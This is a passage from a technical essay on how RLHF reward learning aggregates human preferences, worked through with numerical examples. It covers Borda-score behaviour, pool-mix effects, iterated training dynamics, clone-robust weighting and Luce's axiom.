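| A over B | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Every prediction is off by about 0.15, but the errors cancel in each rule's average. For example, the scores understate A's result against B and overstate its result against C by the same amount.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between actual and predicted averages to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford, but all of them assumed that the win probabilities followed the formula. In 2009 Anderson and colleagues stated the general result, that the fitted scores give the Borda ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated it for reward learning in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

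That last work also explains how an individual's opinion enters the score. Each rater in effect contributes the share of the pool that they like less than the response being scored. Someone who finds a response vastly better than the rest of the pool adds no more than someone who finds it slightly better. In one of its examples, preference learning gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. A rater's contribution also depends on which other responses are in the pool, even though the strength of their feeling about the response does not.

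### Changing the mix

If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, a response will sometimes be compared with itself, which counts as half a win. Including these self-comparisons changes the Borda scores given earlier, but doesn't change their order if the pool is evenly mixed. The scores for three pools are as follows.

| Pool (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
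|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | B, A, C |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.30 | A, B, C |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.435 | A, C, B |

B outranks A whenever C makes up more than two-ninths of the pool, because most of B's advantage comes from beating C. The reward therefore favours B if the developer collects its pairs from an old model that often takes a stance, and A if it uses a model that seldom does. In the third pool, almost every comparison is with A, and C does slightly better against A than B does. C therefore outranks B, although 90 of the 100 raters prefer B to C.

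Not every pair of responses can trade places in this way. The gap between two Borda scores is

$$\sum_z D(z)\big[P(A \succ z) - P(B \succ z)\big]$$

so if A does at least as well as B against every response in the pool, no mix can put B ahead. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, identify a broad class of preferences for which this holds throughout the ranking. They call preferences *strongly transitive* if, whenever $x$ ranks above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, the majority for $x$ over $z$ is at least as large as each of the other two majorities. The hundred raters fail this test, since A beats C by only 55 to 45 while B beats C by 90 to 10.

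Outside that class, the pool can matter a lot. Chen and colleagues study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method related to Direct Preference Optimization that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. In IPO, the trained probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{\beta \times \text{Borda score}}$, and the Borda score depends on the pool. They prove that for any number of responses above two, there are preferences with a consistent majority ranking for which a suitable pool can move the best response to any position except last.

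They also show that if there is a Condorcet winner, it ranks first under some choice of pool. One such pool consists mostly of the Condorcet winner itself, so that it scores about one-half while everything else scores less. But the developer would have to know the winner, or have a good estimate of it, before choosing the pool.

Training on the rewards then magnifies the shift. B's fitted reward is about 0.2 points above A's in the first, evenly mixed pool, and A leads by about the same amount in the second. With $\beta = 10$ and equal starting probabilities, a model trained on the first pool's rewards produces B more than eight times as often as A, while one trained on the second pool's rewards produces A more than nine times as often as B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers training without any penalty for drifting from the starting model. The trained model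 then produces only the response with the highest Borda score, so an arbitrarily small change in the win probabilities can switch its output entirely from one response to another.

### When the pool does not matter

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show when a developer can ignore the mix of responses compared. They rewrite the training penalty as a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted win probabilities across the pairs in the data. This divergence measures how far apart the two probabilities are, and is zero only if they are equal. Pairs that appear more often count for more in the average.

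If some set of scores predicts every win probability exactly, all the distances are zero and the weights make no difference. Any *connected* pool then leads to the same scores, apart from a constant added to all of them. A pool is connected if a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. A pool that compares only W with X and Y with Z is not connected, so it doesn't determine how the scores of W and X compare with those of Y and Z.

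The hundred raters do not meet the condition, because no set of scores can reproduce their votes. The formula equates log-odds with score differences, so the log-odds for A over B (0.41) and B over C (2.20) should add up to the log-odds for A over C, about 2.6. The raters' votes give only 0.20.

Because these numbers conflict, the ranking depends on which pairs the developer collects. Scores fitted to only two of the three pairs can match those two perfectly and still mispredict the third.

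| Pairs collected | Resulting ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C, 0.93 | 0.55 |
| A–C and B–C | B, A, C | B beats A, 0.88 | 0.40 |
| A–B and A–C | A, C, B | C beats B, 0.55 | 0.10 |

Each of the three developers has an accurate, connected dataset from the same population, and nothing in that dataset would reveal a problem.

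The conflict comes from disagreement among raters whose individual rankings are coherent, and it can arise even when every group of raters follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose half the raters score A two points above B and B equal to C, while the other half score A equal to B and B two points above C. Both groups put A two points above C, so A's log-odds against C are 2.0. For A against B, and for B against C, the win probability is 0.88 in one group and 0.50 in the other, which averages to 0.69, or log-odds of 0.80. These two log-odds add up to 1.6 rather than 2.0 because averaging the groups' probabilities is not the same as averaging their scores.

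The formula can still fit when raters disagree in some ways. If half the raters hold one ranking and half hold its exact reverse, every pair splits 50–50 and equal scores fit perfectly. Raters who agree on values can still make choices the formula can't fit if their mistakes don't follow the pattern it assumes.

More data cannot remove the error caused by using the wrong formula. Pukdee and colleagues built two artificial populations with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the population that followed the model. In the other, it fell only from 10.2 to 6.6, even though the estimated scores were by then at least as close to the best fit as in the first.

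Developers can sometimes tell from how they made the pairs that one score per response may not fit the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that one score per response is enough if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently. A dataset in which someone wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one violates this condition, though one score per response may still fit it well.

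With limited data, the choice of pairs matters even if the formula is right. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs agreed with the test labels 82% of the time. The two trained on mostly safety-related comparisons agreed 74% and 75% of the time, and their pairs scored lowest on a measure of how well the training comparisons covered the differences that mattered in the test. The datasets also differ in their prompts and raters, so the result does not isolate the effect of which responses were compared. The test labels came from another reward model, which gives every response a single score, so disagreement among human raters can't explain errors in them.

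### Responses that share parameters

So far each response has had its own score. Under that assumption, if every rater prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y whatever other responses are in the pool. Any rater who prefers Y to a third response also prefers X to it, so X has the higher Borda score.

In practice, a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it cannot fit a separate score to each response. It computes all scores from features of the text using the same parameters, so votes on one pair of responses change the scores of others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that this can reverse a unanimous preference. Their theorem covers models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features, with learned weights, and it holds for the Bradley–Terry penalty and a wide range of others.

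A version of their counterexample needs only two features and three initial responses.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the raters judge a response by the sum of its features, so they rank X first, Y second and Z third. The other third want as little of the first feature as possible, so they rank the responses in the opposite order. The best fit puts a weight of about 0.47 on the first feature and none on the second.

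Adding a near-copy of each response makes six responses and 15 possible pairs. Each copy has 0.001 less of the first feature, and Z's copy also has 0.002 more of the second. All the raters prefer Z's copy to Z, the majority because its total is higher and the minority because its first feature is lower. However, this is the only pair on which they all agree, and it barely affects the fitted weights. The reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks Z's copy below Z.

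Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this by the limited size of the weights. When raters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the penalty, which keeps the weights small. Fitting then puts this limited weight where it reduces the penalty most, on the kinds of difference that appear in many pairs or that separate responses by a long way. The trained reward can therefore fail to reflect a unanimous preference about a rare, small difference.

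Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Three raters and two features are enough in both cases. But the counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For a polynomial of degree 10, the construction uses 112. A model flexible enough to fit every response separately would respect unanimity on those responses, but might still not give new ones sensible scores.

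In all these constructions, the two responses whose ranking reverses have nearly the same features, and the rewards of Z and its copy differ by less than 0.001. The reversals would be harmless if responses with similar features were always similar in substance, but they would matter more if the features barely reflected something people cared about, such as one false sentence in a long answer. The theorems show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in trained reward models.

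A thousand raters rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy instead apply the result to training from written principles, treating each principle as a voter. When there are only a few principles, they are quite likely to all favour the same response. If the reward fails to reflect that agreement, one response can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy also find a remedy, which again depends on which pairs are compared. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the reward again respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length, under some further assumptions. This guarantee also covers responses outside the training data, but the reward can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. Responses sampled from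 a language model won't normally be spread this evenly, and Hollender and Kraiczy present the result as a reason to study how to select or reweight data, not as a finished method.

### Pools that change between rounds

Developers often train models in rounds. The current model writes responses, raters compare them, and developers use the votes to train the next model, which writes the responses for the following round. Each round of training therefore changes the pool of responses that raters compare in the next.

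Chen and colleagues describe this process for IPO with the formula

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta B_t(y)}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $B_t(y)$ is the Borda score against the current pool. The number $\alpha$ sets how far each round starts from the latest model instead of the reference. A second number, $\lambda$, is the share of the pool that comes from the latest model, with the rest coming from a fixed source.

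With the hundred raters, the pool's effect on the ranking can reverse partway through training. Suppose each round starts from the latest model and draws all its responses from it, so that $\alpha = \lambda = 1$, and let $\beta = 5$.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 48% | 14% |
| 2 | 46% | 49% | 4% |
| 3 | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| 6 | 86% | 14% | under 1% |

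The first round favours B because C makes up a third of the pool. That round also makes C rare, and once C's share falls below two-ninths, A has the higher Borda score. A developer who stopped after one round would ship a model that leans towards B, while one who continued would end up with A, the Condorcet winner. Later rounds keep favouring A until the model hardly ever produces the rule that 40 of the 100 raters prefer to A.

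Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of concentration occurs for all strongly transitive preferences, apart from some cases with ties. If each round starts from the latest model, the probability of the top response approaches 1. Anchoring to a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the model still becomes more extreme as $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows. Part of the reason is that comparisons within a pool containing many good responses can distinguish them more sharply. Weak responses lose to all the good ones, so comparisons with them reveal little about which good one is best.

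If the majorities form a cycle, training may never settle. Take three responses, each of which beats the next by two to one, with a fixed reference and a fixed source that both treat them equally. An even mix is a resting point, but it is unstable if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{\beta^2\lambda^2}{108} > 1$$

With a fixed reference model ($\alpha = 0$) and a pool drawn entirely from the latest model, the mix of responses starts to oscillate once $\beta$ exceeds about 10.4. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the threshold drops to about 4.5, and with $\alpha = 1$ any positive $\beta$ and $\lambda$ cause oscillation. Drawing half the pool from a fixed source doubles the first two thresholds. When the mix oscillates, the favoured response changes repeatedly even though the raters' opinions stay the same.

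To test the theory, Chen and colleagues ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses. Oscillation in the 118 cyclic cases and concentration in the 4,924 strongly transitive ones both tended to increase with $\alpha$ and with $\beta\lambda$. The evidence is limited because they applied the formula to tables of four responses and did not train a language model. Also, for each pair of responses, they picked a quality such as helpfulness at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. Using different qualities for different pairs can itself create cycles, so the 118 cases are weak evidence of how often human majorities cycle.

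Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which repeated training outperformed training on a fixed dataset. Their own analysis suggests that Direct Preference Optimization has the same two risks as IPO. They recommend smaller updates, a stronger anchor to a fixed reference and a pool that mixes old and new responses.

### One label per pair, and majority labels

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it ranks responses by Borda score and so can pass over a Condorcet winner. They argue that the theory assumes data that developers seldom have. Labels are expensive, so usually only one rater judges each pair. If every pair has exactly one label, each recorded win probability is 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is the number of pairs it won. A response that won all its comparisons therefore ranks first. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, reward learning selects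 the Condorcet winner whenever the recorded labels contain one.

The weakness of this reply is that the winner in the labels may not be the winner in the population. Suppose that the developer asks one of the hundred raters, chosen at random, about each pair of rules. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.60 × 0.55, or 33%, and B wins both with probability 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%. So B is slightly more likely than A to be the Condorcet winner in the labels, even though A is the Condorcet winner in the population. C wins both its comparisons 4.5% of the time, and in the remaining cases the labels form a cycle. A large model trained on many similar prompts, with one label per pair, may also average over those labels. That would bring it back towards the population's win probabilities, and hence towards Borda.

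Xiao and colleagues propose that developers who can afford several raters per pair record only which response the majority preferred, instead of entering every vote separately. If every pair has equal weight and each response can take any score, the trained reward then follows *Copeland's rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. Among the hundred raters, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first.

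A response that wins every majority comparison has no finite best score, because raising its score always lowers the training loss. Adding a small penalty for large scores keeps them finite without changing the ranking.

Under Copeland's rule, a Condorcet winner stays first however the mix of responses changes, because no other response can gain as much weight from its wins as the one that beats all the others. If the majorities form a cycle, though, the outcome depends on the mix. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In an evenly mixed pool all three tie, but if B makes up 40% and the others 30% each, A comes first because it beats the most common response. Duplicating B would have the same effect.

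Majority labels also treat 51–49 and 99–1 results alike, and each pair needs enough raters to identify the majority reliably. With three independent raters per pair, A's chance of winning both its recorded majorities rises only to 37%, compared with 34% for B. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems already convert votes to majority labels, on the assumption that minority votes are noise.

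Xiao and colleagues' guarantee requires that each response's score can be set independently. Ge and colleagues show that when the scores share parameters, training on majority labels still recovers a consistent majority ranking, provided that some choice of weights can express it. But they also prove that any method that outputs a weighted sum of features and uses only majority preferences must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

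## Near-duplicate options

Among the hundred raters, B has a higher Borda score than A only if C makes up more than two-ninths of the comparison pool. Every extra copy of A or B lowers C's share. A model that keeps rewording the same two answers can therefore change which rule gets the higher reward, even though the developer has learned nothing new about what the raters want.

### Clones and spoilers

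In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman gave voting theory its standard definition of a duplicate. A group of options are *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them, so two options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in either order.

Under his condition of *clone independence*, deleting one of the clones must not change whether any option outside the group wins. It also must not change whether a member of the group wins, so if the deleted clone was the winner, another clone has to win in its place.

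*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The two men split 182,442 votes, so the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677. Vote splitting also gives people a reason to nominate candidates they don't support. Tideman recalled winning a school election after he nominated his opponent's best friend.

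### Copying the leader

Suppose the developer adds two copies of B to the three rules. Each copy has the same record as B against A and C, and the raters split evenly between any two versions of B. If we leave out comparisons of a rule with itself, the Borda scores change as follows.

| Pool | A | Each version of B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.275 |
| One copy of B added | 0.583 | 0.60 | 0.217 |
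| Two copies of B added | 0.5875 | 0.575 | 0.1875 |

A leads after the second copy of B is added. Each copy gives A another opponent that it beats by 60 to 40, slightly better than its average result, and gives B an opponent that it only ties with, which is worse than B's average. Two copies of A would also put A ahead, by 0.5375 to 0.525, while copies of C would extend B's lead. Someone who wanted A to win could therefore submit paraphrases of either A or B.

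The obvious correction is to count all versions of B as one option. Each of the three rules then gets a third of the total weight, however many versions it has. That restores the scores from the evenly mixed pool, 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B, so B leads again.

This removes the effect of the copies but not the effect of C. If the developer withdraws C, A still overtakes B, which contraction consistency forbids. Clone independence allows the switch because no two of the original three rules are clones, so it is the weaker requirement when the developer withdraws a losing option. It is stronger when the developer withdraws the winner and a clone of it remains, because the clone must then win, whereas contraction consistency doesn't restrict which option replaces the winner.

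### Copies that are only approximate

Perfect clones are rare when many people vote. If each of 1,000 raters independently has a 1% chance of ranking a third option between two near-identical ones, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000.

Near-clones are common in generated text, where responses cluster around a few answers. Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models write more fluent paraphrases of the same answer. Prompts can be unevenly spread too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic, which let crowdworkers choose any topic to discuss with the model. If a training method is sensitive to repetition, its developer must check each new batch of data against everything collected earlier, and anyone who can add responses can influence the result.

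One way to define an approximate clone is to relax Tideman's definition. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how far two options are from being clones by the share of voters who rank something between them. A second measure is the average number of places voters would have to move the options to bring them together. A pair can score low on the first measure and high on the second. If nine voters out of ten rank the pair side by side and the tenth puts 98 other options between them, the first measure is 0.1 and the second is 9.8.

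Delemazure then examines three voting rules that are independent of perfect clones. One is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. The others, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, use the sizes of pairwise majorities. With four or more options, none of them stays independent of clones once any share of voters, however small, ranks another option between the clones. But this worst case seems unrepresentative. In data from Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure-skating judges, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under the rules that are independent of perfect clones.

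A developer who collects scattered pairwise votes can't use either measure, because nobody has ranked all the responses. Procaccia and colleagues define closeness by the text instead. They represent each response by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts tend to get similar numbers, and they measure the distance between embeddings. Let $r$ be the rewards learned from a pool, and $r'$ the rewards learned after adding a response $x'$ that lies close to an existing response $x$. Training is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any pool and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that whenever $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$,

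$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \leq \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \leq \delta \text{ for every } z \text{ in the original pool}$$

The copy must get nearly the same reward as the original, and adding it must hardly change any other reward. This requirement is stricter than Tideman's condition in one way, because it limits changes to every option's reward, not only to which option wins.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training fails the test because it ranks responses by their Borda scores. In a counterexample from Procaccia and colleagues, adding an exact copy of the lowest-scoring of three responses reverses the order of the other two.

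### Weighting responses by their surroundings

Exact copies are easy to handle, because a developer can pool the votes on responses with identical embeddings. For near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight. Imagine the set of all possible responses as a region of space. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of that region that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the pool, so responses in crowded areas get less weight. Training then minimises

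$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty with a weight on each pair. The second part, with $\lambda > 0$, keeps the scores finite. The resulting rewards rank responses by a weighted Borda score, in which beating a response with many near-copies counts for less.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square. The middle response has weight 0.25 and the other two have 0.375 each. They then add a near-copy of one of the outer responses, a tenth of the square's side length away from it. The copy gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025, so their combined weight is 0.42, up from 0.375. This increase shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original.

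They prove that this method is robust to approximate clones under four assumptions:

- The developer has fixed an embedding, a distance and a bounded space of possible responses.
- Each rater's preferences vary smoothly, so that the rewards a rater assigns to two responses differ by at most a constant $K$ times the distance between them.
- Each rater votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own rewards.
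- The data covers every pair, and the recorded win probabilities match the true ones.

The proof changes the pool in steps. Adding $x'$ divides the weight of $x$ between the two responses and changes the other weights only slightly. If $x'$ had the same win probabilities as $x$, dividing the weight would not change the rewards. Its win probabilities differ a little, but smoothness limits the difference. The resulting bound on the change in rewards shrinks with the square root of the distance between $x$ and $x'$, so halving the bound requires a quarter of the distance. The theorem doesn't specify what distance is small enough in practice, since that depends on $K$ and on the rest of the pool.

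The weights also do more than cancel out copies. In the square, they were unequal even before there were any copies. For the hundred raters, such differences can decide the result, because B leads only if C's share of the space is large enough. That share depends on the embedding and on how far the developer thinks the space of possible responses extends, not on the votes.

### The Paris experiment

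Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of rater.

| Share of raters | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

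One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons among the three topics. A second dataset, also of 1,000 comparisons, included "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which was in effect a near-copy of food. The researchers trained small neural networks on the embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs.

With ordinary training, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. Borda scores predict this switch. If the simulated raters always followed their interests, romance's score would fall from 0.53 in the first dataset to 0.50 in the second, while art's would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, because art does well against food and romance does badly. With weighted training, each of the three topics had roughly the same average reward in both datasets. The researchers first treated the space of possible responses as a unit cube, which includes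 many points that don't correspond to any sensible answer. They then tried a space closer to the observed responses, and romance again came first in both datasets.

The researchers picked a population that is unusually sensitive to copies, because these raters' majority preferences form a cycle. They don't claim to show how often the problem arises, and the experiment can't show this because it used only one request and no human raters. The experiment is more informative about the correction, which worked outside the theorem's assumptions, since each description appeared in only one comparison and a paragraph about restaurants is not really a rewording of a paragraph about food.

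### A copy that everyone ranks lower

The correction works less well if the raters agree about which copy is better. Suppose the list contains only rules A and B, and 60 raters prefer A while 40 prefer B. The developer adds B′, a copy of B with a clumsy sentence in it, and everyone ranks it just below B. The 60 now rank the rules A, B, B′ and the 40 rank them B, B′, A. A gets 120 Borda points, B gets 140 and B′ gets 40, so B wins. With nine inferior copies, B would beat A even if 90 raters preferred A and only 10 preferred B.

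B and B′ are perfect clones by Tideman's definition, but weighting them as near-copies doesn't restore A's lead. With weights of one-half for A and one-quarter each for B and B′, and self-comparisons counted as half, the scores are:

- A: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.6) = 0.55
- B: (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 1) = 0.575

B still gains from its unanimous win over B′, but the weights limit the effect of adding copies. If the copies share B's half of the weight equally, no number of them can overturn a majority of 75% or more against B. Without weights, enough copies can overturn any majority short of unanimity.

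This case doesn't contradict the theorem, because the smoothness assumption excludes it. If B′ were very close to B, each rater's rewards for the two would be almost equal, and under the Bradley–Terry formula each rater would choose between them almost at random. For even 99% of votes to go to B, some raters would have to value it at least 4.6 points above B′. With rewards that far apart, B′ doesn't count as close to B, however similar the wording.

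Excluding the case is hard to justify, because people can easily notice a difference without caring much about it. Every rater may prefer the version without the clumsy sentence while caring far more about whether the model gives a verdict at all, yet the pairwise votes would be 100–0 on the first and only 60–40 on the second. A unanimous vote sometimes reveals a serious flaw, such as a false medical claim, which is a good reason to reject B′ but not a reason to prefer B to A. The 40 raters now rank B two places above A instead of one only because someone submitted a worse copy of B, so the extra place doesn't show a stronger preference for B, though a defender of Borda might argue that it does.

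Counting every vote between B and B′ as a tie would solve the problem, giving A 0.55 and both versions of B 0.45. But it would discard the raters' unanimous view about which version is better, which a developer who adopted B would want to know.

### Choosing a group, then a member

A developer can use both kinds of information by choosing in two stages. The developer first treats each group of clones as one option and chooses among the groups, then chooses within the winning group. In the example, A beats the group containing B and B′ by 60 to 40, so A wins. If the majority had preferred that group, the developer would have picked B over B′ in the second stage.

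A voting rule is *composition-consistent* if it always gives the same result as this two-stage procedure, whichever way the options are divided into groups of clones. Write $C$ for the rule, $\mathcal{K}$ for a division into such groups, and $C(\mathcal{K})$ for the groups that win when each counts as one option. The condition is

$$C(S) = \bigcup_{K \in C(\mathcal{K})} C(K)$$

This resembles path independence, but it applies only when the batches are groups of clones.

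Berker and colleagues show that composition consistency implies clone independence, while the reverse is false. Their example for instant runoff has twelve voters.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X₁ | X₂ | Y | Z |
| 2 | X₂ | X₁ | Y | Z |
| 4 | Y | Z | X₂ | X₁ |
| 3 | Z | X₂ | X₁ | Y |

X₁ and X₂ are clones. X₂ has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated first and its two votes pass to X₁, which goes on to win even though nine of the twelve voters prefer X₂ to X₁. Clone independence ensures that some version of X wins here, but not the version most voters prefer. If X₁ and X₂ were two wordings of a rule, the developer would adopt the right rule but in the less popular wording.

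Schulze's method is also clone-independent but not composition-consistent. Ranked Pairs meets this stronger condition if it breaks ties by following one chosen voter's ranking, but that gives that voter more influence than the others.

The stronger condition also helps people decide whether to propose an option. Berker and colleagues model candidates who would rather lose to a clone than to anyone else. Under a clone-independent rule, such a candidate never does better by withdrawing, but may have to work through many possible outcomes to see this. A composition-consistent rule can let candidates wait until their group has won before deciding whether to stand, when it is obvious that standing can't help an outsider. Similarly, someone with a better wording for a rule about AI behaviour could submit it without worrying about splitting that rule's support.

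Berker and colleagues also give a procedure for converting almost any voting rule into a composition-consistent one. It finds the groups of clones and arranges them in a tree, since groups can contain smaller groups. It then applies the original rule at each branch. With Borda as the original rule, the procedure selects A in the example with B′.

However, a single rater can make A lose by ranking it higher. Suppose one of the 40 raters who prefer B moves A up one place, to between B and B′. B and B′ are then no longer clones, so the procedure has nothing to group and returns the ordinary Borda winner, which is B.

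Reward models add a difficulty because they rank every response instead of only picking a winner. Berker and colleagues prove that no method that produces full rankings and treats all voters alike can be composition-consistent. The obstacle comes from ties, and they observe that an odd number of voters avoids it.

### Who decides what counts as a duplicate

Tideman's definition identifies clones from voters' rankings alone, but voters can rank two options together for reasons other than similarity. Berker and colleagues point out that if everyone ranks two extremists from opposite ends of politics at the bottom, the two are clones. Among the original 100 raters, B and C are nearly clones because 95 rank them next to each other. Yet 90 of the raters prefer B to C, and the two rules require quite different behaviour from the model.

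Under the definition based on distance, whoever chooses the embedding decides which responses count as near-duplicates. Rules A and B both produce a long account of the arguments on each side, and B adds a short conclusion. An embedding could easily place their responses close together and C's further away, although only 65 of the raters rank A and B next to each other. It could also place a correct answer close to one that differs by a single false number. Halpern and colleagues say that the weighting theorem replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying when two responses count as close.

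That specification can determine the winner even when the raters' preferences stay the same. If the developer treats A and B as two versions of one answer and chooses in two stages, their group beats C, and A then beats B by 60 to 40. If the developer treats them as separate answers and uses Borda scores, B wins.

Someone has to decide which options to group as near-duplicates, as the CoVal researchers did when they merged criteria that repeated the same idea. A developer can ask raters whether two options differ in any way that matters to them. A developer who groups the options only after seeing the votes can steer the outcome, deliberately or not. Fixing the groups in advance prevents that, and recomputing the result under another reasonable grouping would show whether the winner depends on how the options were grouped.

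## When people's judgements depend on what else they are shown

When the developer added B′, a clumsy copy of B, B's Borda score rose even though nobody had changed their ranking of A and B. Adding B′ can also change those rankings. B may look better next to a worse version of itself, and some people who preferred A may then vote for B. No aggregation rule can prevent that shift, because it happens before the developer has any votes to combine.

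A developer who sees only vote totals can't easily tell whether the extra option changed the result because of the method or because the raters judged differently. Choice theorists start by defining precisely what it means for choices not to depend on the other options.

### Luce's axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this condition in 1959. Let $P(x \mid S)$ be the probability that a person picks $x$ when shown the set $S$. The person can be one rater choosing repeatedly or someone picked at random from a population. *Luce's axiom* requires that, for any sets $S$ and $T$ that both contain $x$ and $y$,

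$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}$$

If people pick A twice as often as B from a pair, they must also pick A twice as often as B from a list of ten. When every option has some chance of being picked, this is equivalent to giving each option one score $r$, with

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{r(y)}}$$

For a set of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. It follows that log-odds add along a chain of pairs. Writing $\operatorname{logit} p$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$,

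$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \succ C) = \operatorname{logit} P(A \succ B) + \operatorname{logit} P(B \succ C)$$

The hundred raters' votes broke this chain rule, but choices from longer lists can violate the axiom even when pairwise votes satisfy the rule exactly. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three guesses at someone's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs, and the other half loves cats and doesn't care which word a response uses. Every pair splits 50–50, so the chain rule holds. When people see all three guesses, "dog" gets half the choices and the other two get a quarter each, so the odds of "dog" over "cat" go from 1:1 to 2:1. Under Luce's axiom, the odds would stay at 1:1 and each guess would get a third.

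The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers replaced the recordings with buses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which half of all travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and two companies run equally popular red buses. Under Luce's axiom, two-thirds of travellers would take red buses, although only half prefer them.

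In both examples, each person's preferences stay the same. The axiom fails because the population includes people with different tastes, so a violation doesn't show that any individual's judgement depends on context.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Researchers in psychology and marketing have described three main context effects. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines them by how other options change an option's appeal. The examples with AI responses here are invented.

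- **Similarity:** an option loses appeal when a similar one appears. A detailed answer about back pain loses votes to a second detailed answer, while a brief answer keeps its votes.
- **Attraction:** an option gains appeal when a clearly worse version of it appears. A working program gains votes against a shorter program when raters also see a copy of it with a bug.
- **Compromise:** an option gains appeal when more extreme options appear on both sides. A three-paragraph answer gains votes when raters also see a one-line answer and a two-page one.

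Fixed rankings can produce the similarity effect, as the pet example shows. But they can't increase an option's total share when the list grows, because anyone who ranks the option first on a long list also ranks it first on any shorter list that contains it. Suppose 50 of 100 raters pick the working program from the pair, and 60 of the same 100 pick it when the buggy copy is added. At least ten of them must have changed their judgement. They may have had a good reason, since a list of options can carry information, as Sen argued.

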